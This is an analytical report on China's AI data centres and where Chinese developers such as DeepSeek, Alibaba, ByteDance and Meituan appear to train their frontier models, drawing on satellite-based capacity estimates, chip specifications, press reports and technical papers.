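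Huawei's Wuhu site is the main exception to the northern pattern. It opened in June 2024 as the company's cloud centre for the Yangtze River Delta, according to Moomoo's *Huawei Cloud's national storage and computing network hub node*. Chang and Li's *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* describes a wider computing hub in the city, which Huawei runs with the three state telecom companies to serve Shanghai, Hangzhou, Nanjing and Suzhou. After a broad search of China's main hubs, Cottier and Bye concluded that only Wuhu and VNET's Ulanqab campus were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, although their organisation puts Ulanqab about 50% above Horinger. Wuhu, one of the country's largest AI sites, is only 200 km from Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters, so a company that wants a lot of computing doesn't have to go to a western hub for it.

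Huawei's publicity is a poor guide to the size of any one site. According to Gizmochina's *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (2025), 432 of the company's CloudMatrix systems form a cluster of 160,000 chips that has run for more than two years without a major incident. But when the article appeared in August 2025, Huawei had been making the 910C, the chip these systems use, for well under two years, so that record must belong to earlier equipment. The 160,000 figure is probably the largest cluster the design allows. Gizmochina also reports that the system can train over 1,300 large models at once. With 160,000 chips, that would leave about 120 for each model, which is far too few for frontier pre-training.

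According to the same article, over 1,000 AI applications in finance run every day from Huawei's centres in Gui'an and Ulanqab. Running these applications is inference, which both western hubs are supposedly too remote to handle.

### Why Zhangbei has so little rated computing

Alibaba's Zhangbei site has almost the same IT power as Horinger but only 40% as much rated computing. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) assumes that all the site's chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. Nvidia limited the H20's computing speed to comply with those rules. On Epoch's figures, an H20 needs about two-thirds as much power as an H100, including its share of the server's power, but has only 15% of the rated speed. A megawatt of H20s therefore provides less than a quarter as much rated computing as a megawatt of H100s.

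The US rules did much less to limit how fast the H20 could read its memory, which is what matters most in inference. A chip running a model generates one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's parameters from memory and do fairly little arithmetic with them. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read the whole model. An H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes either chip less than half a millisecond, so the H20 finishes first. A chip can also read the model once and generate a token for each of many users, which adds arithmetic but little extra reading. In this simplified case, the H20 stays ahead until it is serving about 40 users at a time.

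In training, the software processes thousands of tokens together, so the chip uses each number it reads thousands of times. Nearly all the time then goes to arithmetic, which takes an H20 almost seven times as long as an H100. ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, and regards H100-equivalents as a better measure of training strength. If the assumption about chips is right, Zhangbei's 32,000 H100-equivalents are a fair measure of its capacity to pre-train a model but greatly understate its capacity to answer Alibaba's users.

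This makes inference the most likely main use of the site, but Alibaba could pre-train a model on the about 214,000 H20s it would have there if it had no better chips. The H20s would also be very good at generating attempts for reinforcement learning. RCR Wireless' *Top five AI data centers in China* (2025) describes Zhangbei as serving Alibaba's AI research and development, but it was published in March 2025, six months before Epoch AI thinks any of the new capacity was running. Alibaba had been at Zhangbei since 2016, so the description probably refers to its older buildings.

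The evidence for the second half of the new capacity is weak. Epoch's latest image is from December 2025, when construction equipment was still standing around one of the six buildings. Some chillers had snow in their fan openings and others didn't. Working chillers blow out warm air that melts snow, so some were probably running. Epoch assumed that the last three buildings would be finished in early January 2026 and counted them from then on. If those buildings opened late or are still half empty, the true figure could be closer to 16,000.

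The dates also raise some doubt about whether the chips are H20s. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, so Zhangbei would have 14% of them. Alibaba would have had to store half of Zhangbei's chips for at least eight months, until the last three buildings were ready. It may have done that or installed chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, instead. ChinaTalk estimates that each T-Head chip also has about 0.15 times the computing power of an H100, so the site's total wouldn't change much if the two chips need similar amounts of electricity.

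If Alibaba does train models at Zhangbei, it does so in a hub outside the west, 1,300 km from its headquarters. However, engineers at its Beijing offices could visit the site and return the same day.

### Checking the estimates against official totals

Epoch's estimate for VNET's campus is consistent with the official total for Ulanqab. At 16-bit precision, 123,000 H100-equivalents is about 122 exaflops, or 64% of the 190 exaflops that the city reported in October 2026. It is about 71% of the city's AI computing, if that is 171 exaflops. Epoch based its estimate on cooling equipment, while the city presumably added up figures from data-centre operators.

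This agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because almost any estimate would have fit within the city's total. A campus full of H20s would have about 41 exaflops, or 22% of the total, and one full of H100s would have about 178, or 94%. The comparison could only have ruled out an estimate that was much too high, and the city's total might itself be too high, since local officials like to report large numbers. Both figures also use the chips' rated speeds, so they could agree perfectly and still overstate how much useful work the chips do.

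The comparison suggests that Ulanqab's computing is much more concentrated than its long list of projects implies. If both figures are right, one campus has over two-thirds of the city's AI computing, and all the others share about 50 exaflops. Horinger has another 80 exaflops, so the two campuses together would have about 56% of the computing that Inner Mongolia reported in August 2026. This concentration would suit frontier model training better than the same number of chips spread across a hundred small data centres.

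Comparing electricity use is a slightly stricter test. If the computers at VNET's campus run at 60–80% of capacity, which Epoch AI considers typical, they should draw 130–180 megawatts on average. Cooling might bring this to about 210 megawatts at most. Ulanqab's computing industry expects to draw about 1,030 megawatts on average in 2026, so the campus would provide nearly two-thirds of the city's computing with a fifth or less of the industry's electricity. This is possible if the city's other data centres mostly have ordinary servers and weaker AI chips. It would also make sense if the campus has fewer 910Cs than Epoch assumes and the other data centres have more AI chips.

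### How far behind the largest US site they are

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger had 7% as much AI computing as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, which is the largest AI data centre in the world. The gap has since grown. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger has about 5.5% as much and VNET's campus about 8%. The four Chinese sites together probably have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's computing.

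Colossus 2 has 18 times Horinger's computing capacity because it has about seven times the IT power and gets two and a half times as much computing out of each megawatt. Huawei is building another large hall at Horinger, but Epoch AI expects the campus to have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

No Chinese developer has enough chips to fill a site the size of Colossus 2. A company that can get 50,000 or 100,000 good chips needs perhaps 70 to 150 megawatts. Inner Mongolia can supply that much, but so can Wuhu and probably some places closer to Shanghai. If Chinese developers could buy a million chips each, they would need over a gigawatt in one place, and the case for a western hub would be much stronger. The chip shortage therefore makes it easier for them to stay in the east.

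### Which sites the method misses

Three of the four sites are in the north, but the sample is too selective to show what share of China's frontier training happens there. Epoch's analysts found these sites because they were large and new, and had appeared in the news or in company announcements. They mostly leave out data centres that opened before 2024, and say they miss many sites below 100 megawatts. They can easily find a new campus on cleared land in Inner Mongolia, but would probably miss a developer that leased a few floors of a ten-year-old building in Shanghai and replaced the ordinary servers with AI chips.

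How much is disclosed about a site also depends on who owns it. VNET is one of two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the US, so it has to tell investors what it is building. The two listed firms won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Most of the other orders presumably went to landlords that publish much less.

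The four sites are a small part of the whole by any measure:

| Compared with | Share held by the sites |
|---|---|
| China's official AI computing, September 2026 | 9% without Wuhu; about 12% if Wuhu matches Horinger |
| Hebei's official AI computing, June 2026 | 6% (Zhangbei alone) |
| China's data-centre capacity of over 24 gigawatts | About 2% without Wuhu |

The last row uses Everlyn and colleagues' count of more than 1,000 facilities, most of which do ordinary work, so the 2% figure makes the sample look less representative than it is. The gap in Hebei, the leading province, is a more serious limitation, because one site with 6% of the province's AI computing can't show what the other 94% is like. Much of the rest could be in Range's buildings in Langfang.

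Epoch's coverage of the world is much better than this. It estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI computing. The database had 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and now has 99, but most are American. The four Chinese sites have about 5% of the database's IT power, while China has roughly 15% of the world's AI computing, by an earlier Epoch estimate that Tao cites. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, an older dataset of more than 500 clusters and supercomputers, can't fill this gap because its public version hides the identities of the Chinese clusters and rounds their sizes to one significant figure.

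The east has large sites too. Range's campus at Pinghu has about 47,000 H100-equivalents by CAICT's figures, about 50% more than Epoch's estimate for Zhangbei. A list of China's biggest sites that included Pinghu would be less concentrated in the north, and nobody knows how many more large sites a thorough search of the eastern suburbs would find.

The search may also have missed a site larger than all four combined. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports a site at an undisclosed location, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is in one of the hubs. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would power around 700,000 Ascend 910Cs. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's AI chip shipments in the previous year at about 812,000, and says China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. The buildings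 may well exist, but most of the racks are probably empty.

Some frontier training may happen outside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than four times what Epoch finds at Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei combined. Many of these chips are in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use such chips for large training runs, because of latency. Latency would be a problem for a run split between Johor and Beijing, but it is a poor reason to rule out a run entirely in Johor, since engineers can direct it remotely. Legal limits on moving data and chips are more likely to prevent such runs.

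### What the images can't show about use

Even a complete set of images would not show whether frontier models are trained at a site. A hall in Ulanqab has the same rent and needs the same cooling whether the tenant uses it to train a model or to recommend videos. Even if ByteDance is the tenant, the campus has less than 5% of the company's data-centre capacity in China. ByteDance could be training its best models there because the campus has its largest concentration of AI chips, or it could be using the campus to answer queries from Doubao's 345 million monthly users.

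The type of chip at a site is also weak evidence of whether models are trained there. The Ascend chips that Epoch assumes for Ulanqab and Horinger are much faster at arithmetic than the H20, so on paper those sites are better for training than Zhangbei. But Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expect developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. A developer with both kinds might therefore run its models on the Ascends in Ulanqab and do its pre-training on a smaller stock of Nvidia chips elsewhere, quite possibly at a site that satellite analysts haven't identified.

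Frequent thermal images of each site might help a little in distinguishing training from inference. A large pre-training run keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, while inference usually falls when users go to sleep. This test would fail if a company switched its inference chips to reinforcement learning at night. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones, but for the Chinese sites it has only a few high-resolution satellite images: seven of Horinger, four of Ulanqab and two of Zhangbei.

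## What developers have disclosed about where models were trained

Only a developer knows for certain where it trained a model, and Chinese developers disclose very little about location, though they publish a great deal about their training methods. The most specific locations come from unnamed sources, who place DeepSeek's training in China, possibly in Inner Mongolia, and some of Alibaba's and ByteDance's in Southeast Asia, outside the hub network.

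### What a technical report contains

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model is typical. DeepSeek wrote that it had used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, but it didn't name a city or province. Technical papers normally omit the location because readers don't need it to understand the method, whereas they need to know the chips to judge how efficient the training was.

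The V3 figures still show how small a data centre a frontier run could need. At about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 2,048 H800s draw 2.5 megawatts, so Alibaba's 37-megawatt data centre at Zhangbei could hold 15 such clusters. V3 used only a fifth of the 10,000 chips that CAICT considers the minimum for pre-training a large general model, so it could have been trained at some of the sites that fall below that minimum.

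DeepSeek's later reports describe larger models and more elaborate training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training calculations as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens. This gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4, three times as many as for V3. At V3's efficiency, the 2,048 H800 chips used for V3 would have needed more than five months. DeepSeek probably used more chips or faster ones, but even ten times as many H800s would need no more than 25 megawatts.

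*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a part of training that doesn't run on AI chips. When a model learns to work as an agent, it runs commands, edits files and tests programs, and each attempt needs its own isolated environment, or sandbox. One unit of DeepSeek's system has nearly 160 servers with ordinary processors and can run about 380,000 sandboxes at once. Several units share one file system, which suggests that they are in the same data centre or close together. If each server draws about a kilowatt, a unit needs only about 160 kilowatts, far too little to notice from a satellite.

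The sandboxes are idle much of the time while the model generates its next step. DeepSeek can also interrupt the work on the AI chips and resume it later without losing the state of the sandboxes. These features would make it easier to do reinforcement learning on whatever chips are free, perhaps in another city, but they aren't evidence that DeepSeek does so.

### DeepSeek and the Inner Mongolia claim

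The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek was training its models in China, in an article that *The Irish Times* republished as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. People familiar with the matter said the company had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the US export bans took effect. Huawei also had a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou, but they were there to work with DeepSeek's staff on software and chip design, so their presence does not show that the chips were in Hangzhou too.

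The following month, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells, newer Nvidia chips that the US doesn't allow China to buy. Smugglers had reportedly installed the chips in data centres in other countries, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China in pieces. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the equipment passed an inspection before the smugglers dismantled it. According to The Decoder, Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers".

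In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were "likely" part of a cluster at the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald. The official wouldn't explain how the government knew this, but expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

The claim is technically reasonable. If a Blackwell trains 2.3 times as fast as an H800, 4,000 Blackwells could have done V4's pre-training in about five weeks, drawing about 7 megawatts. A cluster that size would fit easily into a rented hall in Ulanqab, Hohhot or almost any other city.

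The Inner Mongolia location depends on a single unnamed official who wasn't sure of it. American intelligence agencies may well have good information on smuggled chips, but US officials were also debating which chips to sell to China at the time, which gave them reasons to publicise a violation. The official didn't name the model but said it could appear within a week. The official probably meant V4, DeepSeek's next major release, which appeared in preview two months later. In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was still building a data centre in the region. The official may have been referring to an early part of that site, a building DeepSeek rented, or something analysts had misidentified.

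If the official was right, DeepSeek trained a frontier model in a western hub, well over 1,000 km from its headquarters. This would be the best example so far of a company doing what the hub plan's supporters hoped for, although with chips that the Chinese government could hardly have planned on.

DeepSeek may also have trained V4 at more than one site. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that these would draw 23 megawatts and could handle DeepSeek's current inference as well as much of its post-training. He doesn't think the evidence shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's chips. The company could have pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips in one province and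 done reinforcement learning, a post-training stage, on Huawei chips in another.

### Training in Southeast Asia

The *Financial Times* article cited two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20. The companies usually leased the data centres from non-Chinese owners, which US rules allowed after the Trump administration scrapped a regulation meant to prevent it.

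The article doesn't identify which Qwen or Doubao models the companies trained abroad, how many chips they used, or how much of the training they did there. Alibaba and ByteDance didn't respond to requests for comment. The report relies on two unnamed people, but it is more convincing than most evidence of that kind because the companies had an obvious motive and the region had many data centres with high-end Nvidia chips. A data-centre operator in Singapore told the newspaper that training there was "an obvious choice", though operators have a commercial interest in saying so.

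This is also the best evidence against ChinaTalk's view that latency makes foreign chips unsuitable for large training runs. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is about 4,400 km from Beijing, more than four times as far as Gansu's Qingyang cluster. If ByteDance can train a leading model there, distance from its engineers isn't what keeps it out of Gansu, and the quality of the chips, technicians and buildings must matter more.

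Chinese technology companies can't send private data out of the country, so they have to adapt models to Chinese clients' records in China, whatever chips are available there. Pre-training is easier to move because it mostly uses public text. A Chinese developer could therefore pre-train a model in Malaysia and customise it in Hebei. It would still need a domestic data centre for the customisation, but not one large enough to pre-train a frontier model.

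Since November 2025, most of the reporting on training locations has been about DeepSeek. Chinese developers still had the same reason to train abroad in early 2026. Donald Trump decided in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a better chip than the H20, but Deccan Herald reports that shipments were still stalled in February 2026. Developers may have moved some training runs back to China since then as the supply of domestic chips grew, but there is no good public evidence on how many.

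If Alibaba trained a Qwen model in Malaysia, that choice doesn't show that it prefers Hangzhou to Inner Mongolia. The company may not have compared the two, because it couldn't get enough of the chips it wanted in either place. Export controls would then be the main reason Qwen and Doubao runs are absent from the western hubs, and their absence would be weak evidence about the west's latency, staffing or electricity.

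Satellite evidence linking a developer to a campus doesn't establish that the developer pre-trains models there. Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance uses VNET's campus in Ulanqab, but even if it does, the company could be using the campus for inference and later stages of training while it pre-trains abroad. Alibaba's H20s at Zhangbei would also be consistent with this split.

### What Alibaba's and ByteDance's engineers have published

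Engineers at both companies have written detailed papers about their training clusters. ByteDance's 2024 paper on MegaScale, its training system, describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips. It explains how engineers found faulty machines and kept the network from slowing the others, but these methods would apply equally in Beijing, Ulanqab or Johor, so they don't show where the model was trained.

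Alibaba's 2024 paper on HPN, a network for training large models, describes a design based on a data-centre building with a power limit of 18 megawatts, enough for about 15,000 chips. Alibaba wanted most training jobs to fit inside one building. Eighteen megawatts is about half the IT power of Alibaba's 37-megawatt data centre at Zhangbei, and about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for the company's newer campus there. In 2024, at least, Alibaba was planning to do large training runs in single buildings, which it could find in the east, rather than on giant new campuses.

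Both papers are old for this field, and either company may now use a different design. The papers are better evidence of what a training site needs than of where it is.

### Meituan's run on 50,000 Chinese chips

On 17 June 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Thirteen days later, the Beijing-based food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan states on the model's page, *LongCat-2.0*, that it did the full training run on "AI ASIC superpods", groups of specialised AI chips with very fast connections. Pre-training covered more than 35 trillion tokens, and Meituan never had to return to an earlier checkpoint to recover from an error.

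The page doesn't give the chips' maker, number or location. The trade outlet 数智前线, in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), quotes Meituan's own introduction to the model, according to which pre-training took just over a month on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. 赵 (2026), in *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？*, also attributes the figure to an official disclosure. xyzlabs is therefore probably wrong to report, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, that Meituan has never officially stated the number and that the figure of 50,000 comes from Chinese media and guesswork.

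The xyzlabs newsletter also says Meituan made key operations 14% more efficient and reached over 30% of the chips' rated speed. 赵 instead gives these figures for a Shenzhen team's post-training of DeepSeek's V4. The newsletter seems to have combined the two projects, so it isn't a reliable source for the details of Meituan's run.

The chip count, training time and model size are consistent with one another. By the rule of thumb used above for V4, LongCat-2.0 needed about 10²⁵ calculations. Cunningham estimates this would take 1.7 million chip-days on Huawei's Ascend 910B, or about 33 days with 50,000 chips. He assumes the chips train at 30% of their rated speed and lose much time to failures.

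数智前线 reports that the chips were Huawei Ascends, which Meituan hasn't confirmed. Cunningham favours the 910B, but the newer 910C looks at least as likely. Cunningham's reason is that Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, and a 910C has 128. But a 910C consists of two processors in one package, with 64 gigabytes each, and software can treat them as separate accelerators. Meituan's superpods also have up to 48 machines, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which is built from 910Cs. If Meituan used 910Cs and counted each processor separately, its 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 chips.

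At 1.4 kilowatts per 910C, the cluster would need about 35 megawatts with 25,000 chips or 70 with 50,000. VNET's campus in Ulanqab has three to six times that much IT power, and Huawei's in Horinger has at least twice as much. Huawei's Wuhu site could probably hold the cluster too, as could many smaller sites that Epoch's analysts would miss.

Knowing who owned the chips would narrow down where the model was trained. Meituan is one of the largest internet customers for Ascend chips, according to 数智前线, and showed a preview of the model at a Huawei Cloud conference in June. If it rented the cluster from Huawei Cloud, the likely sites would be Horinger, Ulanqab, Gui'an and Wuhu. All four are in hubs, and only Wuhu is outside the west. But appearing at a supplier's conference is weak evidence of renting its data centres, and Meituan may just as well have bought the chips and put them in a leased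 building in Hebei.

Meituan had been working towards this since 2023. In 2025 it trained a smaller model on tens of thousands of accelerators, according to its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). In November 2026 it released LongCat-2.5, again trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to 秦 (2026) in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*. The engineers arranged the work to keep most communication inside a superpod, which helps when chips have little memory. Links between superpods still have to be fast, so the whole cluster was probably on one campus.

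LongCat-2.0 was comparable to frontier models in size, but Cunningham found that it performed near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in independent tests, well below the leading models. LongCat-2.5 is much stronger, scoring between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 on several benchmarks. China can therefore train a very capable model without Nvidia chips. This makes the western hubs, where Huawei has much of its known capacity, more likely to host such training runs than they were when every serious developer needed American chips.

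### Other runs on Chinese chips

Companies are proud of training on Chinese hardware, so they disclose more about these runs than about runs on Nvidia chips. But they usually describe the chips without naming the city where the training took place.

Baidu, the search company, switched on a cluster of 34,000 of its own Kunlun chips in April 2025 and has trained ERNIE 5.1 on Kunlun chips, according to 数智前线. It is unclear from the article whether Baidu used that cluster for ERNIE 5.1, or where the cluster is. Huawei trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. Cunningham uses that run as a benchmark for Meituan's. Any of Huawei's large campuses, in the west or in Wuhu, could hold that many chips.

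iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition software and the Spark models, gets closer to naming a place. In 2023 it and Huawei built a platform of over 10,000 Ascends called Feixing-1. Huawei assigned hundreds of people to the project, and at its peak over 1,000 engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei, a city in the Yangtze River Delta hub. A second platform, with about 30,000 chips, was partly in operation by June 2026. The engineers' location is good evidence that new hardware needs a great deal of support, but they may have been connecting to chips somewhere else. Huawei's team at DeepSeek's headquarters raises the same difficulty.

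The Shenzhen project is linked to a city because local officials wanted to publicise it. In June 2026, according to 赵, a team from Hetao College, two other Shenzhen institutions and Huawei adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4 on a cluster of 910Cs, completing more than 1,500 steps without interruption. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) appears to cover the same work, since SLAI is the college's English abbreviation. The team was in Shenzhen, and the cluster may have been too. But DeepSeek had already pre-trained V4, so the project doesn't show where that pre-training took place.

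State telecom companies are more open about their data centres. China Telecom opened a pool of about 10,000 Chinese AI chips in Lingang, Shanghai, in 2024, and it trains its TeleChat models on Chinese hardware, so Lingang is a strong candidate for where they were trained. The same year, China Mobile opened large AI centres in Hohhot, which is in a western hub, and Harbin, which isn't in any hub. These companies have to take the hub plan more seriously than private firms do, and their models aren't among China's best, so their choices are a poor guide to where DeepSeek or Moonshot train.

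For three of the leading private developers there is even less to go on:

- **Moonshot** reported in 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on H800s. Cunningham thinks it still keeps Nvidia chips for its most important runs and estimates that Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. On his figures, 5,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do this in about 50 days, and they would need only some 10 megawatts.
- **Z.AI** may have trained GLM models at Range's campus in Pinghu, which CAICT links to its research and development.
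- **Tencent** is building its largest AI centre in Ningxia, according to Caixin, but an unfinished centre can't have trained the models it has already released.

### Which runs fit on the hub map

We cannot say with confidence that any recent flagship model from a leading private developer was trained in a hub. The table gives the best available guess for each developer.

| Developer and model | Chips | Location | Evidence for the location | In a hub? |
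|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | China | Unnamed people, about DeepSeek's training in general | Plausible, but which hub is unknown |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Reportedly several thousand Nvidia Blackwells, plus some Ascends | Perhaps Inner Mongolia | One unnamed US official | Plausible, in the west |
| Alibaba and ByteDance, models of 2025 | Nvidia, number unknown | Southeast Asia | Two unnamed people | Probably not |
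| Meituan, LongCat-2.0 | Over 50,000 Chinese accelerators, probably Ascends | Unknown | Location of Huawei's large sites | Plausible, perhaps in the west |
| Z.AI, GLM models | Unknown | Perhaps Pinghu | CAICT, on research and development | Plausible, in the east |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Probably Nvidia | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Tencent, Hunyuan models | Unknown | Unknown | None for finished models | Unknown |
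| Baidu, ERNIE 5.1 | Kunlun, number unclear | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra | About 6,000 Ascends | Unknown | Location of Huawei's own sites | Plausible |
| iFlytek, Spark models | Over 10,000 Ascends | Perhaps Hefei | Where the engineers worked | Plausible, in the east |
| China Telecom, TeleChat models | Chinese chips | Perhaps Lingang | The company's cluster there | Plausible, in the east |

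A training run in China is more likely than not to take place in a hub, even if the developer never considered the East Data West Computing plan. Hebei, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou alone have nearly half of China's official AI computing, and the hubs also include Beijing, Shanghai and the rest of the Yangtze River Delta. It is harder to determine whether any flagship model was trained in a western hub. The most direct evidence is a single official's guess about DeepSeek.

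The gaps in the table also reflect developers' incentives. A company that discloses training on Huawei's chips can expect praise from Chinese officials, while one that trains on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips could expose its suppliers by naming a city. Publicizing even a legal lease in Malaysia might attract new American restrictions. Developers therefore have the most reason to hide the runs that use Nvidia's best chips, which probably include many of those behind China's strongest models.

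## What developers are building and hiring for

Even when a company doesn't disclose where it trained a model, its largest building sites are hard to hide, and it has to advertise for engineers. China's frontier developers are now planning much larger data centres than any they are known to have used, and the biggest appear to be for Inner Mongolia, especially Ulanqab. However, the most detailed plan is for inference, and the developers still advertise nearly all their jobs in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai.

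### DeepSeek's campus in Ulanqab

On 30 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was developing a data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab. According to *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian summary of the article, DeepSeek would own the campus and lease additional capacity from other companies. People familiar with the project expected part of it to be running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Other reports, including *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026), repeated the story within days but relied on the same unnamed people.

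Nine days after Bloomberg's story, China Daily published *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). Its sources, also unnamed, said that DeepSeek and the local authorities had discussed working together but hadn't committed to a data centre of this kind. By early September, Bloomberg was describing the data centre as one that DeepSeek was building. The two sides may have reached an agreement in August, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

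China Daily also reports that DeepSeek was leasing equipment from local providers on a limited scale. If "local" means in Ulanqab, DeepSeek already has some computing there. This would fit the US official's claim that DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, since a few thousand chips would be a limited scale compared with a gigawatt campus. It would fit equally well with DeepSeek renting a few servers to answer users' questions.

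DeepSeek probably can't pay for the whole campus yet. It had recently raised $7 billion, according to ServerNews. A gigawatt of buildings and chips would cost about $16.5 billion on ChinaTalk's figures for a data centre with Huawei systems, or $38 billion at the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for VNET's campus in the same city. The $7 billion would pay for between 180 and 420 megawatts if DeepSeek spent all of it in Ulanqab. That would be a very large site by Chinese standards, and it is a more realistic guess for the first few years than a full gigawatt.

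### What the Huawei chips are for

In September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the campus. Epoch AI thinks VNET's campus has about the same number of chips, though it assumes they are an older chip. If a 950DT needs as much power as the older chip, 160,000 of them would draw about 220 megawatts, which fits TechNode's statement that they would take up only part of the site.

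Huawei can't quickly deliver the 950DT chips DeepSeek plans to order. A shortage of high-quality memory and other parts will limit production to hundreds of thousands in 2026, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's article. Huawei also has other customers to supply, so the order could take more than a year to fill. All of this comes from anonymous sources discussing a confidential deal. DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg, and Huawei had no immediate comment.

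DeepSeek wants Huawei's 950DT chips for inference. One of Bloomberg's sources said the company had no current plans to train on them, even though Huawei designed and promoted them for training. DeepSeek tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but still relied on Nvidia's.

The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* gives a different impression. Two people told it that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had described training on more domestic chips as a major priority. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Both reports could be true. Liang may have meant other chips, or DeepSeek may plan to start with inference and try training later. The sources may also differ over whether reinforcement learning counts as training.

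If Bloomberg is right, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, is about to put its largest known data centre in a western hub and use it first to answer users' queries. The 2021 plan did not intend the western hubs for this kind of work, known as inference. The campus would be a success for the plan's effort to move computing inland, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek will pre-train models there, since the company's Nvidia chips could be anywhere.

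### Z.AI's data centre

According to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), Z.AI has finished building a data centre of about one gigawatt that uses only Chinese chips, and part of it is already operating. The site is meant for training and developing the company's frontier models.

This report also originated with Bloomberg, which cited a single unnamed person. Tom's Hardware notes that this person didn't give the site's location, cost or construction timetable. A later Bloomberg article, republished as The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), names Z.AI and DeepSeek among the companies building data centres of a gigawatt or more in north and northwest China. That area includes Inner Mongolia, which has a hub, and provinces that don't, so Z.AI's site could be a short train ride from its Beijing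 headquarters or more than 1,000 km away.

Nobody has reported how much of the site is running. Z.AI has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but it isn't clear whether these are at the new site. Five such clusters of Ascend 910Cs would draw about 70 megawatts, or 7% of a gigawatt. Filling the whole site with Huawei systems would cost over $10 billion, based on ChinaTalk's prices. Z.AI raised $555 million when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January and has sold more shares since, but it is still a fairly small company, with annual sales approaching $1 billion. "Finished" therefore probably refers to the buildings and power supply, with most of the chips still to be installed.

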